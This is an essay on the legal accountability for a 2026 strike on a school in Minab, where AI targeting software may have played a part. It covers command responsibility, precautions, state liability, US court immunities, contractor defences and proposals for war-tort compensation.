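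In some AI cases, it is easier to prove that the commander knew of the risk. A commander who trusts a normally reliable analyst may have no reason to suspect a particular file, but experts have warned repeatedly that AI systems pass on old data and that people trust them too much. A commander who has heard those warnings and still skips the checks has a weaker defence. However, if the supplier or the commander's own staff presented the system as reliable, the commander is in much the same position as one misled by an analyst.

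### What a commander should have known

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are also criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control. This applies if they knew or "should have known" of the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Just Security describes a narrower rule, under which the commander must have known or consciously disregarded clear information, but the statute applies that rule only to civilian superiors. The admiral who ran the campaign would therefore be held to a stricter standard than Hegseth, who is a civilian.

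Even the stricter test would probably not make commanders liable for most mistaken strikes, because it requires that a subordinate committed a crime. If every subordinate made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the commander to prevent, whether an analyst or an AI system misled them.

The law treats the two versions differently only if someone below the commander did wrong. An analyst is a subordinate, so a commander has to prevent the analyst's crimes. Software cannot commit a crime, but the commander still has to prevent crimes by the soldiers who operate it. If they knowingly approved civilians as targets from a generated list, a commander who should have known could be liable, just as with a list typed by hand.

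Rona thinks the people who set policy are more exposed to prosecution than those who fired the missiles. A lower-ranking soldier would be liable only if the orders were manifestly unlawful or the soldier knew they were unlawful. Hegseth's attacks on "stupid rules of engagement" could become evidence against him, but prosecutors would have to show that his words led to changes in the rules and that those changes led to the strike.

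Just Security considers a court-martial for dereliction of duty more realistic than a war crimes trial. Under Article 92 of the US military code, prosecutors would have to prove that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it. They would not have to prove that the service member intended to attack a school.

The law may currently excuse reliance on a machine more readily, because the duty to check its output is less clearly defined. The armed forces have written rules about expired targets and missing reviews, so an officer who ignored those rules neglected a definite duty. The case of the Chinese ship showed that there is no common standard for checking AI output, so an officer accused of checking too little could reply that nobody had said how much was enough. The Pentagon could remove this excuse by writing down a standard.

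Article 92 also covers only people subject to military law, which, according to Just Security, means those in uniform. On that reading, it would cover neither a civilian analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency nor an engineer at Palantir.

### Feasible precautions

Armed forces must take feasible precautions, meaning they must do what is practically possible to verify targets and spare civilians. The main source of this duty is Article 57 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the general duty as customary law. A commander acting in good faith can still breach this duty, because it concerns the attacker's actions rather than intentions.

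Relying on an analyst has never been enough on its own to excuse a commander. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) explains that commanders who attack from a distance normally depend on intelligence services but still have to assess how reliable the information is. The committee that excused leaders over Belgrade also said that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence.

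Völkerrechtsblog argues that a commander who uses AI must assess the reliability of the software as well as the target information. If this is right, using AI adds to what the commander must check without providing a new excuse for errors. Commanders cannot reasonably be expected to inspect a neural network, but they can ask how often it has been wrong, how old its data is and whether anyone has compared the target with a recent image.

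The Minab strike looks unlawful whether or not Maven contributed. In *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, Boothby (2026), a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, stresses that investigators must judge planners on the information available to them at the time. He adds that the long military build-up before the war gave planners every opportunity to choose the first day's targets carefully. Journalists identified the school from public sources, so military staff could presumably have done so too. Rona thinks the attack "almost certainly" violated the duty of precaution.

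Boothby also says that Iran appears to have breached its own duty by locating a school beside a military compound. This may be a fair criticism, but it does not release an attacker from the duty to verify.

Bo sees a possible separate breach in how staff set up the software. She writes that such platforms let planners choose their datasets and can flag old ones, so not using those functions would itself be a failure of precaution. Later reports suggest that Palantir added such checks only after the strike. If so, the fault lies more with whoever accepted the system without those checks than with whoever configured it.

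Woodcock and Dorsey raise the most serious worry about AI and this duty. Lawyers judge what is "feasible" and "reasonable" partly by how competent forces normally behave. If forces get used to approving targets quickly, a very short review may come to seem like all that is feasible. The law would then excuse more mistakes even though its text had not changed.

A crowded office of human analysts could lower the standard in the same way, but it could not work as fast. A court could also refuse to treat the pace as unavoidable, since a commander who chose to strike 1,000 targets in a day could have struck fewer. Time pressure is a much better excuse for a ship's captain when a missile appears to be on its way.

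Breaching this duty is not automatically a crime. Rona, who worked on the Rome Statute's list of the elements of crimes, says that its drafters deliberately left precautions out because they thought the standards too vague for criminal punishment. He finds another route to prosecution in the US War Crimes Act, which incorporates a 1907 rule that attackers must take "all necessary steps" to spare buildings devoted to religion, art, science or charity. Schools are not listed, so Rona has to argue that a school fits one of these categories. A prosecutor might hesitate to rest a case on that argument, though Rona notes that no time limit would prevent a future administration from trying.

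### Whether a reasonable mistake is a breach by the state

Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces and agencies do, even if no individual culprit has been identified. Kumar points out that if the United States broke the law of war in Minab, it owes full reparation, including compensation. But lawyers dispute whether a reasonable mistake breaks the law at all.

On the strict view, the law forbids attacks on civilian buildings, so attacking a school is a breach whatever the attacker believed. Boothby writes that the attack appears to have broken the rules protecting civilians and civilian buildings. The United States holds that an attacker complies with the law if they believe, reasonably and in good faith, that the target is military. Rona also doubts that a good-faith mistake breaches the rule against targeting civilians, and bases his argument on the duty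 to take precautions instead.

The strict view is attractive because victims need not prove what happened inside a foreign headquarters. But commanders never have perfect information, and a rule that nobody can be sure of obeying may do little to guide them. The choice of view matters less in practice in the Minab case because the mistake was probably unreasonable. Human Rights Watch (2026) said that the strike "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake".

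On the strict view, it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine made the error. On the American view, a court would ask whether it was reasonable to trust the source, and the state could hardly claim that its own software was an outside source that had misled it. A commander might reasonably have been unaware of the analyst's 2019 note about the school, but the United States would find it harder to plead ignorance of something its own staff had written.

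The United States has paid compensation for earlier military errors, whether or not automation was involved. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over the airliner that the Vincennes shot down. They settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability. The United States also paid China $28 million for the damage to its embassy in Belgrade and $4.5 million for the people killed and injured there.

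Iran would find it harder to bring a case over Minab. In the airliner case, it relied on a civil aviation treaty and a 1955 friendship treaty with the United States. The United States announced in 2018 that it was ending the friendship treaty. Neither country belongs to the International Criminal Court.

Even a willing tribunal would need facts the Pentagon has not released. In *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, Trumbull (2026) argues that this law is poorly suited to giving the public the quick clarity it wants after an attack kills civilians. Nearly every legal test depends on what someone knew or could have checked, and outsiders can rarely establish that from photographs of the damage.

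### The al-Shifa factory and the American courts

Victims who sue in American courts face a different obstacle, as the owners of a Sudanese factory discovered. On 20 August 1998, two weeks after al-Qaida bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum. Officials said the plant was linked to Osama bin Laden and to chemical weapons production. Their main physical evidence was a soil sample, which they said contained a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX.

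Critics soon disputed the evidence. Officials had at first denied or not known that the plant made ordinary medicines, and they learned only after the strike that the businessman Salah Idris had bought it earlier that year. Tests that Idris commissioned found no trace of the chemical. The government unfroze his assets in 1999 but never withdrew its claims about the plant.

The owners sued. By the time the case, *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries v. United States*, reached all nine active judges of the federal appeals court in Washington, the owners were arguing that the government had broken international law by refusing compensation and had defamed them by linking them to bin Laden. The court dismissed the case in June 2010. The majority held that it could not decide these claims without judging whether the attack had been justified, a political question that the Constitution leaves to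 the president and Congress. Four judges agreed with the result but thought the claims failed for ordinary legal reasons. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

The court never examined whether the soil sample was reliable. Under the same reasoning, a court would dismiss a suit by a family from Minab before considering what Maven recommended or what an analyst had written. The dismissal would therefore protect the government equally in both versions of the school example, without anyone having to offer an excuse.

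Other rules would probably also stop such a case. The law that lets people sue the US government for negligence excludes harm suffered in foreign countries and harm from combat in wartime. The military can make voluntary payments to victims, but Kumar notes that these are not an admission of wrongdoing and are not meant to compensate them fully.

### What protects the companies

AI adds a possible defendant, the software company. When a government analyst makes a negligent mistake at work, US law normally substitutes the government for the analyst in any lawsuit, and the government has its own immunity. A software company is private, so a victim might hope to sue it instead.

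Courts had ruled out many lawsuits over military errors before modern AI. Relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the makers of the Aegis system as well as the government. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both claims. It held that soldiers owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they direct force against in combat, and that allowing suits against the manufacturers would impose such a duty indirectly. The court thought it made no difference that the ship had fired on civilians by mistake.

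A second protection comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Supreme Court case about a military helicopter. A supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

This defence may fit AI less well than a helicopter. The government can approve the design of an escape hatch, but it can hardly specify how a language model will respond to every intelligence file, especially if the company developed the model for civilian customers. The requirement to warn could also matter, because Anthropic's warning about using Claude in autonomous weapons would help the company in a case about that danger, while a company that kept quiet about a known fault would be in a weaker position. The protection for combat might still defeat the claim,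 although its limits are unsettled. In 2025 the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Hencely v. Fluor*, a case about a contractor accused of ignoring military instructions.

Crootof argues in Lawfare that nobody should expect private companies to guard against the military's misuse of AI. This division of labour is sensible, since the military decides whom to attack. But if the company is immune because it served the military, and the military is immune because it was fighting, the victims have nobody to sue. The families of those killed when the airliner was shot down in 1988 were already in this position.

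### Paying for accidents without proving a crime

In her 2022 article *War Torts*, Crootof proposes to fill this gap by requiring states to pay for the civilian harm they cause in armed conflict, whether or not the act was lawful. A tort is a civil wrong for which someone must pay, as when a driver injures a pedestrian. War crimes trials would continue alongside tort claims.

Under this proposal, victims would have to show that a state's attack harmed them, but not what the commander believed or why the software made an error. It would therefore not matter whether the mistake came from an analyst or a machine. States would also have a financial reason to prevent accidents by whatever means worked best. The amount a state owed would rise or fall roughly in proportion to the number of mistaken strikes, and the state could not reduce it by arguing that the AI's errors were unforeseeable.

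The proposal has several weaknesses:

- States would have to agree to it, and those that bomb most have the most to lose.
- A rich state might treat the payments as a price for killing civilians. Crootof's answer is that criminal law would still apply, but few mistaken strikes are crimes.
- A country defending itself against invasion would have to pay for lawful strikes that harmed civilians, perhaps while the invader refused to pay for anything.
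- Victims would still need proof of who attacked them. This is easy when fragments of a Tomahawk lie in the rubble and much harder where several forces use similar weapons.

The third objection seems the strongest, though an agreement could let a defending state recover its costs from the aggressor. Payment also falls short of accountability in Bovens's sense, because a finance ministry could transfer the money without any official explaining what had happened. A claims body with the power to demand documents would come closer, but states would resist handing over documents more than paying.

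### What states have agreed about machines

States have at least agreed in principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, endorsed this in 2019 as one of eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia joined the consensus.

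The principle rules out the simplest excuse, that the machine was responsible. But it is not legally binding, and it does not say which human is responsible or what should happen to that person. Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly be blamed for an autonomous weapon's choices, and the states responded by declaring that humans remain responsible.

The same countries met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. Ziegler (2026) also reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that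 they failed to agree on a mandate for a binding treaty. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028.

The treaty talks run by consensus, so one country can again prevent a treaty in 2028. Even if the talks produced one, it might not cover decision-support software such as Maven, because they concern autonomous weapons. Commanders who relied on that software would then still be judged under the rules written for people misled by other people.
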